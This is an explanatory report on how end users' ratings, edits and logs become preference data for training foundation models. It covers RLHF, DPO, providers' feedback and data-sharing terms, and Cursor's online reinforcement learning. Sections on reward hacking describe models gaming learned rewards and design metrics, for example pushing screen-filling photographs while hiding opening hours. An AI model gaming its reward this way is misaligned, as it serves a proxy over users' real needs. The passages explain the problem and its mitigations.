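# How Customers' Feedback and Preference Data Steer Foundation Models on Style and Product Quality

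## Background: turning judgements of taste into a training signal

Foundation models are large, general-purpose AI models on which companies build other products. Their makers first train them on very large collections of text, code or images, then adjust how they behave in a second stage called post-training. Much of post-training uses preference data, which are records of which output a person judged best among two or more for the same request. The best-known way to use this data is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces RLHF's roots to economics, philosophy and optimal control as well as recent machine learning.

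Paid annotators supply much of this data. The people who use finished products could supply far more, and they judge work they actually need, but they usually have no direct contact with whoever trains the model.

### From the end user to the model provider

A small company might sell an app that builds websites. A baker enters her opening hours, adds a few photographs, and the app returns a finished site. A large AI laboratory trained the model that writes the page, and the company pays for access to it. The baker is the end user, the company is the application builder, and the laboratory is the model provider.

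The pages load and the order form sends orders, but users find the pages dull because they all have the same centred headline over the same row of boxes, whether the customer sells bread or insurance. The application builder can see when the baker complains, tries again or cancels her subscription, and it can reword its instructions to the model or add templates. But the model's tendency to write dull pages comes from its weights, the internal numbers set during training, and usually only the provider can change those.

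Britain's competition regulator, the CMA, organised its 2023 review of the market around much the same chain. Mondaq's *The UK CMA's AI Foundation Models Initial Report* lists its levels as the development of the models, their use in applications and other markets, and the consumer's experience. Under the EU's AI Act, an application builder that integrates an AI model into its own system is a "downstream provider". Sayssa (2025) points out in *Downstream provider* that the term applies even if the same company made the model. A laboratory that runs its own chatbot therefore fills two places in the chain, and its users' feedback has a much shorter path to the model's developers.

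### Why no test settles a question of style

A provider can train a model on some tasks without asking for anyone's opinion. A program checks whether a sum is right or code passes its tests, and training rewards the model when the check succeeds. *StoryAlign* (2026) credits this method with much of the recent progress in mathematics and programming, and contrasts those fields with writing, which has no standard solution to check against.

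*Good Benchmarks* (2026), a guide to writing test tasks for AI models, gives a rule of thumb for telling the two kinds of task apart. Two experts read the task description and each writes a checking program. If the task is well specified, any answer that passes one program also passes the other. The guide rejects "make this game more fun" as a task because the grading would be subjective, and "make my site less dull" fails for the same reason. One designer would check for more white space and another for a bolder colour, and a page could easily pass only one of those checks.

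Choubey, Saxena and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Design Taste through Verifiable Synthetic Environments and Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, studied almost exactly the baker's problem of generated pages that build and run but look weak. Taste is not arbitrary, they note, because experienced designers agree on many failures, such as cramped spacing and low contrast, though they agree more about rule-bound matters like typography than about colour harmony. They then tested how much of the judging could be automated. An automatic measure counted only if it matched the experts' choice in at least 85% of the comparisons where it showed a clear difference, and if it was stable, sensitive to planted defects and hard to game. Of 16 measurements that a program can take from the rendered page, 7 qualified, as did 6 of the 10 broader dimensions scored by AI judges. Automatic measures can therefore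 catch part of what makes a page bad, but the rest still requires a person to compare two pages and choose between them.

People who judge by looking also make mistakes. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), which deals with rewards for coding models, reports that human evaluators of web pages tended to favour impressive-looking pages that did not work properly. Using a rubric, a written list of criteria, reduced this tendency and made the evaluators agree more with one another. A single vote on a page combines judgements of style and usability, and without a rubric, style can easily outweigh usability.

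### Explicit feedback, implicit feedback and corrections

Explicit feedback is a judgement that a person gives on purpose. For example, a baker might click a thumbs-down button or write that her site looks like every other bakery's. Google PAIR's *Feedback + Control*, a guide for product designers, says a team can read the comments for themes and change the product, or feed the judgements directly into the model as a signal. Such feedback is fairly clear but very scarce. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 1 to 3% of users ever click thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

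Implicit feedback is a judgement that the company infers from behaviour, such as when the baker regenerates her page four times and publishes the fifth version. Lambert gives re-rolling an output and closing the tab as examples. Every user produces this evidence without extra effort, but it is ambiguous. The baker may close the tab because the page is bad or because she has to take bread out of the oven. Google PAIR notes that someone who clicks on an item may be trying to dismiss it or giving in to passing curiosity. *Learning through Discernment* (2026) explains that systems that learn from clicks therefore treat them as relative preferences. The baker liked the fifth page better than the other four, but she may not have liked it.

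Chang and colleagues paid 59 workers to question language models while a website recorded their mouse movements and, through the webcam, roughly where they were looking. For answers shown side by side, a predictor using only the text picked the worker's favourite 55% of the time, barely better than chance. Adding the reading behaviour raised accuracy to 64%. The sample is small (695 side-by-side tasks), and the workers chose topics they knew little about, which probably made their preferences harder to predict from the text.

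Corrections cut across the two categories. Suppose the baker replaces the headline "Welcome to our website" with "Sourdough from 6 a.m." If she sends the new headline to the company to show what was wrong, her feedback is explicit. If she only wants her page fixed, it is implicit. In both cases the record contains something that a vote lacks, namely a better version. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, set out three ways to train on such an edit:

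- The trainer can treat the edited text as an example to imitate. This goes wrong if the user stopped halfway and the result is still poor.
- The trainer can treat the original and the edit as a pair, with the edit as the winner. This assumes only that the user made the text better.
- The trainer can count how much the user changed and treat the amount as a cost, which training then tries to lower.

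In their experiments, which used simulated users, a combination of the methods did better than any one alone.

Users also give feedback during conversations, and researchers disagree about how useful it is. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found that learning from this feedback helped on short test questions but not on longer and more complex ones. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, think it is more useful than generally believed. They had two models revise answers from real conversations, with and without the user's feedback. The feedback raised the share of problems that the revision resolved from 70% to 89% for the larger model and from 26% to 53% for the smaller one. However, an AI judge decided which problems were resolved, and on these real conversations it agreed only weakly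 with human annotators (a Cohen's kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so the exact figures are uncertain.

A further difficulty is that some of the remarks in their data apply only to the user who made them. One user asked for a pasta recipe and then said that it should be vegan. That remark is useful for serving this user but is a poor reason to make everybody's pasta vegan. An AI filter classed 47.9% of the remarks as applying to anyone who might ask the same question. In the website app, "I can't read the menu on my phone" would belong in that group, while "make it purple" would not.

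### From choices to scores: the Bradley–Terry model

Votes and clicks arrive as wins and losses, while most training methods need numbers. The usual bridge is a formula that the statisticians R. A. Bradley and M. E. Terry published in 1952. It gives every output a score r and relates the scores to the chance that a judge prefers page A to page B:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If the scores are equal, the chance is 50%. If users choose page A over page B 70% of the time, exp(−(r_A − r_B)) must equal 0.3/0.7, so the score difference is ln(7/3), about 0.85. A 90% win rate would mean a difference of ln 9, about 2.2. Lambert stresses that only differences matter, so scores of 0.85 and 0 describe the same preferences as scores of 100.85 and 100.

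The formula also predicts preferences between pairs that nobody has compared. If A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, the two score differences add up to about 1.69, so A should beat C about 84% of the time. Real preferences may not be this consistent. RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* notes that people's preferences drift while they are labelling, depend on context and framing, are sometimes circular, and have many dimensions that a single number cannot capture. The score also cannot distinguish a population in which every user chooses A 70% of the time from one in which 70% of users always choose A and 30% always choose B. Lambert nevertheless calls the formula a useful approximation that often works well in practice.

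### Reward models, reinforcement learning and DPO

The app's logs cover only pages users have already seen. To train on new pages, the provider needs a reward model, which stands in for the user by predicting people's judgements and giving each output a score.

Engineers usually make a reward model by adding a small final layer to an ordinary language model so that it outputs a single number. They feed it the baker's request with the page she chose, then the same request with the page she rejected. They put the difference between the two scores into the Bradley–Terry formula, which gives the probability that the model assigns to her choice. The training error, or loss, is the negative logarithm of that probability. The loss is about 0.36 if the chosen page scores 0.85 higher, 0.69 if the two pages tie, and 1.21 if the rejected page scores 0.85 higher. Training adjusts the model's weights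 to reduce the average loss over all the pairs.

"Chosen" means only better than the alternative shown. As Lambert notes, a useful pair may contain two good answers or two bad ones, so one of two dull pages is still labelled "chosen". The approach works largely because telling a good answer from a bad one is much easier than producing a good one. For example, the baker can pick the better of two pages even though she could not design the page she wants.

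Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the standard RLHF procedure in three phases. The provider first fine-tunes the model on good examples of the task. It then collects comparisons and trains the reward model. In the last phase, reinforcement learning, the model writes a page, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm shifts the weights so that high-scoring pages become more likely. This cycle repeats many times without a person in it. The quantity that the algorithm tries to raise is

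average reward − β × (distance from the starting model)

where the distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the model's output probabilities have moved, and β sets the price of moving. The penalty keeps the model close to the sort of output on which the reward model is accurate. It also helps to preserve variety, since otherwise training might settle on one high-scoring page and serve it to every bakery in the country.

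Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, gets by without the separate reward model. They start from a known result: for any given reward, the best model under the penalty has an exact formula. It takes the starting model's probability for each output, multiplies it by exp(r/β) and rescales. Read in the other direction, the formula gives the reward in terms of the model itself:

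r = β × ln(new probability / starting probability) + a term that depends only on the request

The last term is the same for both pages because they answer the same request, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula, which depends only on differences. Engineers can compute the remaining loss directly from the baker's two pages. Training raises the probability of the chosen page relative to the rejected one, with each measured against the starting model. With β at 0.1, matching a 70% win rate requires that ratio to grow by a factor of (7/3)^10, or roughly 4,800. A page consists of thousands of small pieces of text, so slight changes in the probability of each one can multiply to a factor that large.

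DPO takes less compute and is simpler to run than reinforcement learning. Lambert reports that it remains widely used, even though it performed slightly worse in several comparisons. During training, DPO can make the chosen page less likely, as long as the rejected page's likelihood falls faster. Basic DPO also learns from a fixed set of outputs, often from older or different models, which is a suspected weakness.

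### On-policy data and reward hacking

On-policy data is training data generated by the same version of the model that is being trained. In reinforcement learning, the model is called the "policy". The reinforcement-learning phase of RLHF produces on-policy data because the model always learns from outputs it has just generated. Lambert observes that people use the term more loosely with preference data, to mean outputs from the current family of models.

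Feedback from an application tends to fall short of even the looser standard. The website company's logs contain pages from whichever model version the provider was serving at the time. If the provider receives them half a year later, its next model may no longer have the faults in those pages. When a user like the baker edits a page, at most the original is on-policy, because she wrote the edited version herself. How much this matters is unsettled. Lambert considers on-policy data important but concedes that the need for it is not well documented. He describes recent open models whose developers took the chosen answers from a strong outside model and the rejected ones from a weak one, on the theory that the contrast between the answers matters more than which model wrote them.

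Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without doing what its designers wanted it to measure. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe it as a gap between the true objective, which nobody can observe directly, and the proxy that training uses instead. They connect it to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

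In the website app, users might tend to choose pages with large photographs, so the reward model scores large photographs highly. Reinforcement learning pushes in that direction until every site opens with a photograph that fills the screen, with the opening hours far below. The scores go up, but the bakers' customers cannot find out when the shop is open. Lambert describes the typical curve, in which the training reward keeps climbing while real quality peaks and then declines. He distinguishes this from overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. A model that hacks its reward earns higher scores on new requests too, but the score is an imperfect measure of quality. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) adds that reward hacking is especially likely when preference data is limited, and that it grows as the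 model drifts away from the outputs on which the reward model trained. An application builder with few votes to pass on will probably encounter it.

Hand-written measures can be gamed in the same way. One measure used by Choubey and colleagues rewards pages whose gaps follow a consistent scale, so making every gap identical can raise a page's score. They therefore paired it with a measure of proximity, which falls when the gaps are made identical. They also set aside a family of training tasks for human review whenever the reward from the AI judges was rising while a separate score, from experts or from a judge not used in training, stayed flat.

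## The channels by which application builders pass feedback to model providers

When a baker complains to a website company that her page is dull, the company stores the complaint in its database, and it often goes no further. To pass it on to the model provider, the company can send ratings through a software interface, vote in the provider's own tools, share its logs, or report on models that it tests before release. It can also pay the provider to train a private version of the model on its users' choices, which leaves the general model unchanged. These routes differ in how much of the baker's judgement reaches the provider and in whether the provider may train on it.

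### Feedback endpoints

A feedback endpoint is an address where an application can send a judgement of an earlier output. Cohere, which trains language models for businesses, describes a simple one in its developer guide *Sending Feedback* and says there that it uses this feedback to improve its models.

Suppose the website company uses a Cohere model to write headlines. Each headline comes back with an ID, which the company stores. When the baker clicks thumbs-down, the company's software sends Cohere that ID and a field called "good_response" set to false, which is all Cohere requires. The ID links the rating to that particular headline.

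If the baker rewrites the headline, the company can also send her version, in a field called "desired_response". Cohere then has an original and an edit, enough for a training pair. A separate function accepts ratings of two or more outputs for the same request, with 1 for the one the user chose and 0 for the one she passed over. Cohere's sample code marks every edited output as not good, so a headline in which the baker changed one comma gets the same rating as one she rejected, and Cohere can tell how close the original was only from the edited text.

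It is unclear whether the feedback endpoint still works. A screenshot in the guide dates from December 2023, and the sample code calls Cohere's older Generate endpoint, which the company deprecated in September 2025 (Cohere, 2025). Cohere's list of deprecated endpoints did not include the feedback endpoint.

Salesforce sells software for sales and customer service and runs some of its AI features on other companies' models, so it is both an application builder and a platform for its own business customers. *The Einstein Audit and Feedback Data Model in Data Cloud* (Bhonsle, 2024) describes what happens when a sales agent asks for a pitch email. Salesforce removes personal details from the request and sends it to the model. It then scores the answer for safety, restores the personal details and shows the agent the email. If the agent accepts, edits or regenerates the text, Salesforce records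 that as implicit feedback.

If the agent clicks thumbs-down, the application sends a short record to the feedback endpoint. In Salesforce's own example it has five fields:

- an ID for this piece of feedback
- a "generationId", which identifies the output
- the rating, "BAD"
- a comment that the summary was confusing and incomplete
- the source, "HUMAN"

Salesforce stores the record in Data 360, its data platform, and cuts the comment to 1,024 characters. The customer's staff can then run Bhonsle's query, which joins four tables to show each request beside the model's answer and the rating.

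The record almost certainly stays with Salesforce and its customer. Salesforce says the feedback fields are meant to let customers identify and filter feedback in their own data store. According to Salesforce's *Trust Layer*, the company has zero-data-retention agreements with model providers such as OpenAI, under which the providers do not keep the data that Salesforce sends. Even if OpenAI received the agent's thumbs-down, it should have no stored email to attach it to. The feedback can still improve the product without changing the model's weights. Guidance for Tableau, Salesforce's data-analysis product, suggests using it to improve prompt templates, the standard instructions that an application sends to the model.

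Bhonsle also notes that a Salesforce application may translate the model's answer, or split it into several, before the agent sees it, which would complicate training on such ratings. The agent then rates the altered text without knowing that the model wrote something else. Salesforce keeps the altered version in a separate table, so an analyst can see what the agent rated. A provider that received only the rating and the ID would mistakenly attribute a clumsy translation to its model.

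### Ratings in the provider's own tools

Providers also collect judgements directly from developers who try out models on a provider's website, such as Google AI Studio. Google's *Feedback* policy covers thumbs up and down, written comments and two kinds of vote. In "Inline Preference Voting", the developer occasionally sees two answers to the same request side by side and picks one. "Build Arena" applies the same idea to AI Studio's Build mode, where a model writes a whole application.

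With each vote or rating in the ordinary chat window, Google records the conversation history, any uploaded files, the answers, the model's settings and which model produced each answer. In Build mode, it records the developer's instructions, the generated code and the resulting application, along with the vote and any comment. For side-by-side votes, it records every option shown and which one won. Google may use all of this data to improve its products and machine-learning technology.

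A side-by-side vote gives Google the request, two outputs and choice that the Bradley–Terry formula requires. Because Google knows which model wrote each page, it can exclude votes on versions that no longer matter to it. A lone thumbs-down is less useful for the formula because it doesn't show what a better page would look like.

In its equivalent tool, the Playground, OpenAI collects feedback only on single answers. OpenAI's *Sharing feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data, and API inputs and outputs* explains that the feedback button is off until an organisation's owner enables it. Members then see a thumbs-down on each answer, and clicking it lets them send OpenAI a comment with the whole conversation up to that point, including uploaded files.

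The person voting in these tools is usually a developer at the website company who is testing the model with an invented request, not the baker. The developer may well be a better judge of the page than she is, but he doesn't have to sell bread from it. In Google's AI Studio, developers who log their application's traffic can also open a real request and rate the answer. Google then receives that log entry with the rating, although the judgement is still the developer's.

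### Opt-in sharing of logs

Logs can include every request an application's users make and every answer they get, which is far more than a developer could rate. Providers do not train on this traffic by default when the customer is a business. OpenAI has followed this rule since March 1, 2023 for its API, the interface through which other companies' software uses its models. Anthropic's *About the Development Partner Program* states the same default, as does Google's *Data Logging and Sharing* for projects with billing enabled. All three companies invite customers to opt in.

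| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a business can share | API requests and answers, evaluation data, fine-tuning data, Playground feedback | Claude Code sessions sent through Anthropic's own API | Logs that the developer picks and groups into a dataset, and ratings of logs |
| Who cannot take part | Accounts with zero data retention; Enterprise customers cannot share requests and answers | Accounts with zero data retention | Users of unsupported models, such as the Imagen image models |
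| What it gets in return | Free daily tokens for eligible organisations, and some discounts | No payment or discount stated | No payment or discount stated |

OpenAI compensates eligible organisations with free tokens, the word fragments by which providers measure and bill usage. Each organisation gets up to 1 million tokens a day on a group of larger models and up to 10 million on a group of smaller ones, or a quarter of those amounts if it is in one of the two lowest usage tiers. OpenAI's *Good News! Extended* dates the scheme to December 2024 and extends it past its original end date of April 30, 2025. OpenAI promises 30 days' notice before ending it.

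OpenAI is closing the services behind two smaller incentives for sharing data. It offered customers up to seven free runs a week of evaluations they shared, but OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists November 30, 2026 as the closing date for the evaluation platform. It also offered cheaper use of models that customers trained by reinforcement learning on shared data, but it is closing its fine-tuning service too.

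Companies earn free tokens according to the volume of their traffic, so one that generates routine product descriptions gets the same allowance as one whose logs are full of careful corrections by designers. This matters because logs of requests and answers often omit users' reactions, which a provider needs in order to learn about style. If the baker types "less corporate, please", her reaction is logged as part of the next request. If she instead fixes the headline in the website company's editor, or gives up and closes the tab, the log doesn't record what she thought, and the company would have to send that information separately.

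Anthropic's programme suits this purpose better in one respect. For most of a session in Claude Code, its tool for programmers, the user asks for a change, looks at the result and asks for another, so the conversation itself contains the corrections. However, the programme's participants are mostly using Anthropic's own product. A website company that calls Claude to generate pages for bakers cannot contribute those calls, because the programme excludes API traffic unrelated to Claude Code.

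That limit appears in Anthropic's description of the programme. The clause in its *Service Specific Terms* is wider and lets Anthropic use "the data that Customer submits to the Services", including to train models, once the customer has switched the setting on. Anthropic keeps shared sessions for up to two years, even if the customer leaves the programme. The *Service Specific Terms* also allow it to retain data from certain "Covered Models" for safety reviews, regardless of any zero-retention agreement, but customers do not opt in to training by using those models.

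Submitted feedback is the main exception to the no-training default. OpenAI treats feedback in the Playground as one way of opting in, and submitting it also submits the conversation. Anthropic's contract for schools forbids it to train on the customer's content but lets it use feedback about its services "at its own risk and without obligation to Customer". The two clauses could conflict when a customer pastes the offending output into a complaint. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2024) similarly excluded paid customers' prompts and answers from product improvement but covered "direct communications and feedback" under separate privacy terms. A company that never agreed to share its logs may therefore still share parts of them when it submits complaints.

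With Google's datasets, the developer chooses which logs to share. Google's *Logs and datasets* guide suggests collecting "challenge sets" of cases where the developer wants the model to improve. The website company might send 200 requests that all produced the same centred headline. Google could see from this set where its model fails, but not how often, because the set leaves out the pages that users liked. Google handles shared datasets under the terms for its unpaid services. Human reviewers may read and annotate the data after Google has separated it from the customer's account, and Google may train models on it. Ordinary logs expire after 55 days at most, and a project can keep up to 1,000 logs in datasets by default, so datasets suit hand-picked examples better than bulk data.

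### Early access and written reports

Some customers try models or features before release and send the provider feedback, mostly as written comments. A developer at the website company might write that a new model handles order forms well but puts a purple gradient behind everything. The provider can learn more from that comment than from many thumbs-down clicks, because it describes the fault. The comment also arrives while the provider can still change the model, which avoids the delay that makes ordinary logs outdated.

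But no training algorithm can use the customer's report as it stands. Someone at the provider has to read it, decide whether other customers would agree, and turn it into something usable, such as a new test, an instruction to annotators or a set of example pages.

Early testers are also a selected group. When Amazon introduced tools for customising its Nova models in 2025, its cloud business, AWS, named five early-access customers: the coding company Cosine AI, a computer-science laboratory at MIT, Volkswagen and two of Amazon's own departments. These customers can probably describe problems precisely and spare engineers to do so. Their preferences may have little in common with those of a small company serving bakers.

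Under its *Service Specific Terms*, Anthropic provides pre-release services "as-is", warns that they may not be suitable for production use, and limits its liability to $1,000 or the fees the customer paid over the previous twelve months, whichever is lower. Permission to train on testers' data varies by programme. Anthropic's consumer privacy page gives joining its "Trusted Tester Program", which provides access to early versions, as an example of explicitly opting in to training. Arena, a public site where visitors compare anonymous models, lets anyone test pre-release models, which it shows under codenames.

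### Fine-tuning on the customer's own pairs

The website company can pay for a version of the model that suits its own users instead of persuading the provider to change the general model. It writes a file in which each line holds a request, the page the user chose and the page the user rejected. The provider runs direct preference optimization (DPO) on those pairs and returns a private model. Other customers keep using the original.

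Google Cloud's *About preference tuning for Gemini models* recommends preference tuning for preferences that are hard to capture with labels or with examples to imitate. The service accepts only text, but this includes the code of a web page. Tuning adds an adapter, a relatively small set of extra weights, to the general model. A customer can supply up to 10 million pairs, but Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using preference tuning* advises at least 100 to 500 examples for the best results, which even a small company could collect.

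Google recommends that the customer first train the model to imitate the chosen pages, usually for one or two passes through the data, and then train it on the pairs. The first step reduces the risk that DPO makes even the chosen pages less likely.

The customer can also set β, which controls how strongly tuning penalizes moving away from the starting model. Google recommends a value between 0.01 and 0.5. To match a 70% win rate at 0.5, the model must raise the odds of the preferred page over the other by a factor of (7/3)², or about 5.4. At 0.1 the factor is about 4,800, so a model tuned at 0.5 stays much closer to the original. Google warns that the model stops learning if β is zero. DPO multiplies the model's change in log-probability by β before comparing the two pages. At zero it scores every pair as a tie, so the loss stays at 0.69 whatever the model does, and training can't reduce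 it.

OpenAI's guide to DPO fine-tuning describes much the same service, which OpenAI recommends for adjusting things like tone and politeness but not for teaching a model an entirely new task. OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning platform. It stopped accepting new customers on May 7, 2026, and in July it shut out organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start training jobs until January 6, 2027. Tuned models stop working when OpenAI switches off the model they are based on. GPT-4.1 and its tuned versions will be switched off on January 14, so a company that tuned GPT-4.1 on the last permitted day could use the result for eight days. In the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, one customer asked whether the money and computing spent on such a model would be wasted.

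Other providers have moved in different directions:

- Cohere retired all its fine-tuning in September 2025 and cut off access to models that customers had already tuned.
- Google still offers preference tuning, and its sample code uses Gemini 3.5 Flash. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* announced general availability of supervised fine-tuning (training on examples to imitate) for the newer Gemini 3.8 Flash on November 20, 2026, without mentioning preference pairs.
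- Microsoft lists DPO among its three fine-tuning techniques. davevoutila (2026), in *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*, a post on a Microsoft blog, announced that existing customers could go on training those two older OpenAI models.
- AWS recommends DPO on its Nova models for adjusting tone and style, but AWS's *Customizing Amazon Nova models on SageMaker AI*, which covers the newer Nova 2, names supervised and reinforcement fine-tuning and leaves out preference pairs.

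A company that loses its tuned model can train another on the same preference pairs, although they may be out of date by then. If no provider will tune a new model on them, the company has to go back to rewriting its instructions or hoping that the next general model produces fewer centred headlines.

Providers do not normally train their general models on a customer's tuning data. Anthropic's terms treat this data as the customer's content, and OpenAI trains its own models on it only if the customer opts in. This is the route's main attraction for the website company, but it also means the provider learns nothing from the company's 500 judgements about bakery pages unless the company agrees to share them.

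### Why application builders hold feedback back

The most obvious reason is confidentiality. A request to the website app may contain the baker's prices, her suppliers' names or plans for a second shop. Providers offer some protection. OpenAI says it reduces the amount of personal information in training data, Google removes the link to the customer's account before reviewers see a log, and Anthropic does not associate training data with other customer information. But OpenAI and Google also ask customers not to share confidential or sensitive material. A company that makes websites may be able to manage this, but a law firm or a hospital would have to withhold most of the logs from which a provider could learn how professionals want their documents to read.

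Sharing feedback may also require the end user's consent. OpenAI and Google both make the customer confirm that it has the necessary permissions, which puts the work and the legal risk on the website company. The company would have to tell its bakers, in terms they understand, that a laboratory they have never dealt with may train on their words. Anthropic informs all members of an organisation that joins its programme, but those members are the customer's staff, and their work may contain other people's data.

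Useful feedback also costs money to produce. Collecting a thumbs-down requires a button, a stored ID and some code to send it. For a comparison, the company pays to generate two pages and has to show both to a user who wanted one. Expert judgements cost even more. A company that has paid designers for 500 good comparisons will want to use that data for its own model before considering giving it away.

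Even a company that could bear these costs has a reason not to share its data, because the benefit goes to everyone. Suppose that preparing the data costs the website company $5,000 in staff time and legal advice, and that the resulting improvement is worth $100 to each of 1,000 companies that build websites with the same model. Sharing would create $100,000 of value, but the company that did it would lose $4,900. Each of the others reasons the same way, so nobody shares and the pages stay dull. Economists call this a free-rider problem. Competition makes it worse, since the other 999 companies include the firm's direct rivals. If its users' good taste set its pages apart, sharing the data would give those rivals the same advantage.

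A provider may compete with its customers if it sells its own website builder or coding assistant. The exchange of data is also unequal, because providers restrict which models customers may train using their services. Google's 2024 terms, for instance, barred customers from using the Gemini API to develop competing models.

Providers have answered these worries in two ways. One is to argue that sharing benefits the customer who does it. On an older opt-in form, OpenAI told customers that their data would help its models become "better at solving your specific problem", as well as improving general capabilities and safety. This argument has some merit. If few other companies make bakery pages, a provider that receives examples of them will improve on the task that matters to the sender. The argument is weakest where many companies do similar work, which is also where rivalry is strongest.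 Anthropic openly presents its programme as a way to improve Claude's coding "across all users". That appeals to a customer's goodwill, or to its wish for a better tool next year, but the customer still has a reason to leave the sharing to others.

Providers can also pay customers to share data, as OpenAI does with free tokens. In the example above, any payment over $4,900 would make sharing worthwhile for the company, and the provider could afford it if it captured a modest part of the $100,000. But OpenAI pays by volume, and no equivalent allowance exists for a well-explained correction, so the offer appeals most to companies with plenty of harmless traffic and least to those with a few expensive expert judgements.

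An application builder with enough users and engineers can train its own model, as Cursor and Krea have done, to keep the benefit of its users' feedback for its own product.

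## Cursor: accepted and rejected code as a reward

Cursor is a code editor whose AI models suggest and write code. Its maker, Anysphere, started as an application builder that sold access to models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and later began training its own. It trains them partly on what programmers do with the code they receive. Cursor's users therefore judge the code that Anysphere trains on, and they then get the retrained model, sometimes within hours.

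Programmers are unusually well suited to this kind of training because they accept, ignore or rewrite suggested code all day, while the baker judges a new website perhaps once a year. The code a programmer accepts also stays in a file, so Cursor can check later whether it is still there.

### When a suggestion is worth showing

Cursor's oldest model of this kind, Tab, predicts the programmer's next change. Tab can show a suggestion whenever she types a character or moves her cursor, and she can accept it by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day.

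A wrong suggestion distracts her, and at many moments even a perfect model couldn't know what she is about to do. Tab therefore has to learn when to show nothing. Jackson and colleagues explain their method with three rewards:

- 0.75 if the user accepts the suggestion
- −0.25 if she rejects it
- 0 if Tab shows nothing

If p is the chance that she accepts, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

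0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Showing nothing earns 0, so a suggestion is worth showing exactly when p, its chance of acceptance, is above 25%. At 40%, the expected reward is 0.30 − 0.15 = 0.15, so Tab should show the suggestion. At 10%, it is 0.075 − 0.225 = −0.15, so Tab should show nothing.

The threshold depends only on the ratio between the two rewards. If an acceptance has a reward of a and a rejection has a reward of −b, showing a suggestion has a positive expected reward when p, the chance of acceptance, exceeds b/(a + b). With rewards of 0.5 and −0.5, Tab would need more than a 50% chance. In the example, one accepted suggestion offsets three rejected ones. Cursor chose that ratio based on its own judgement of how much interruption programmers will tolerate, so users' behaviour determines p but not the threshold.

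Cursor's actual reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and on the chance to jump to another place in the code and suggest more there. Accounting for size seems necessary, because otherwise a closing bracket would get the same reward as a ten-line function, and the model would probably learn to suggest many closing brackets.

Cursor changed Tab's weights to make bad suggestions rarer, because it wanted to use what Tab had learned about the code. It could instead have left the model alone and added a filter. According to Jackson and colleagues, the programmer Parth Thakkar found in 2022 that GitHub Copilot, a rival tool, did this. A small separate model computed a score from 11 facts about the situation, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. Copilot showed nothing if the score was below 15%.

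### Training on the current model's suggestions

Cursor trains Tab with a policy gradient method, a type of reinforcement learning that lets the model vary its behaviour and then makes the well-rewarded actions more likely. It rests on a theorem that says how to adjust the weights to raise the average reward:

gradient of average reward = average of (reward × gradient of the log-probability of the action taken)

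A gradient is the direction of change in the weights that increases a quantity fastest. Each accepted suggestion therefore moves the weights toward making that suggestion more likely, scaled by 0.75, and each rejected one moves them toward making it less likely, scaled by 0.25.

Suppose Tab shows 100 suggestions in situations where users accept 40%. The 40 acceptances add 30 to the total reward and the 60 rejections subtract 15, so training makes Tab more likely to make suggestions in those situations. Where users accept only 10%, acceptances add 7.5 and rejections subtract 22.5, so Tab gradually stops making suggestions. This works without anyone calculating p or programming the threshold into the model.

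The theorem holds only if the actions come from the model being trained. After one update, the existing data comes from the previous model. Cursor therefore releases the new version to users, records how they respond to it, and trains again. Each round takes 1.5 to 2 hours, which allows 12 to 16 rounds a day. If requests arrived evenly around the clock, each round would cover roughly 25 to 33 million of them. Cursor can train this quickly on new data only because it controls both the editor and the training. A model provider that receives an application's logs months later can't come close to that speed.

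This method provides no feedback on suggestions that Tab doesn't show. If Tab has stopped making suggestions in some kind of file where programmers would now welcome them, the only way to discover this is to show some occasionally. Every user therefore spends a small part of the working day testing suggestions that Tab would otherwise have withheld.

### Fewer interruptions

The Tab model that Cursor trained in this way makes 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and has a 28% higher accept rate. Jackson and colleagues don't state either model's accept rate. If both figures are relative changes, the number of accepted suggestions rose by only about 1% (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.011). The table shows the effect on 1,000 suggestions, assuming the old model had an accept rate of 30%.

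| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions shown | 1,000 | 790 |
| Accept rate | 30% | 38.4% |
| Accepted | 300 | 303 |
| Rejected | 700 | 487 |

On this assumption, programmers get the same amount of useful code and about 30% fewer unwanted suggestions. That is a real improvement for a product that runs at every keystroke, but the model got better at choosing when to make a suggestion more than at writing code. The accept rate alone would have been misleading, since a model can raise it by showing only the suggestions it is most confident in. It also doesn't measure whether the programmer deleted the code a minute later.

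### Composer: a new version every five hours

Composer is Cursor's agent model. The programmer describes a task, and Composer reads the relevant files, edits them and runs commands until the task is finished. Feedback on Composer is harder to interpret than feedback on Tab because programmers don't accept its work with a single keypress. They may keep half of an edit, ask for changes, or undo everything the next day.

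Cursor first trains Composer in simulated coding sessions. But Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, argue that the person is much harder to simulate than the computer. They therefore extended Tab's method to Composer. One cycle has five steps:

1. The editor records how users respond to the current version.
2. Cursor turns billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards.
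3. The training system calculates new weights from the rewards.
4. Cursor runs the new version through its test suites to check that it hasn't become worse at something.
5. If the results are good, the new version goes to users.
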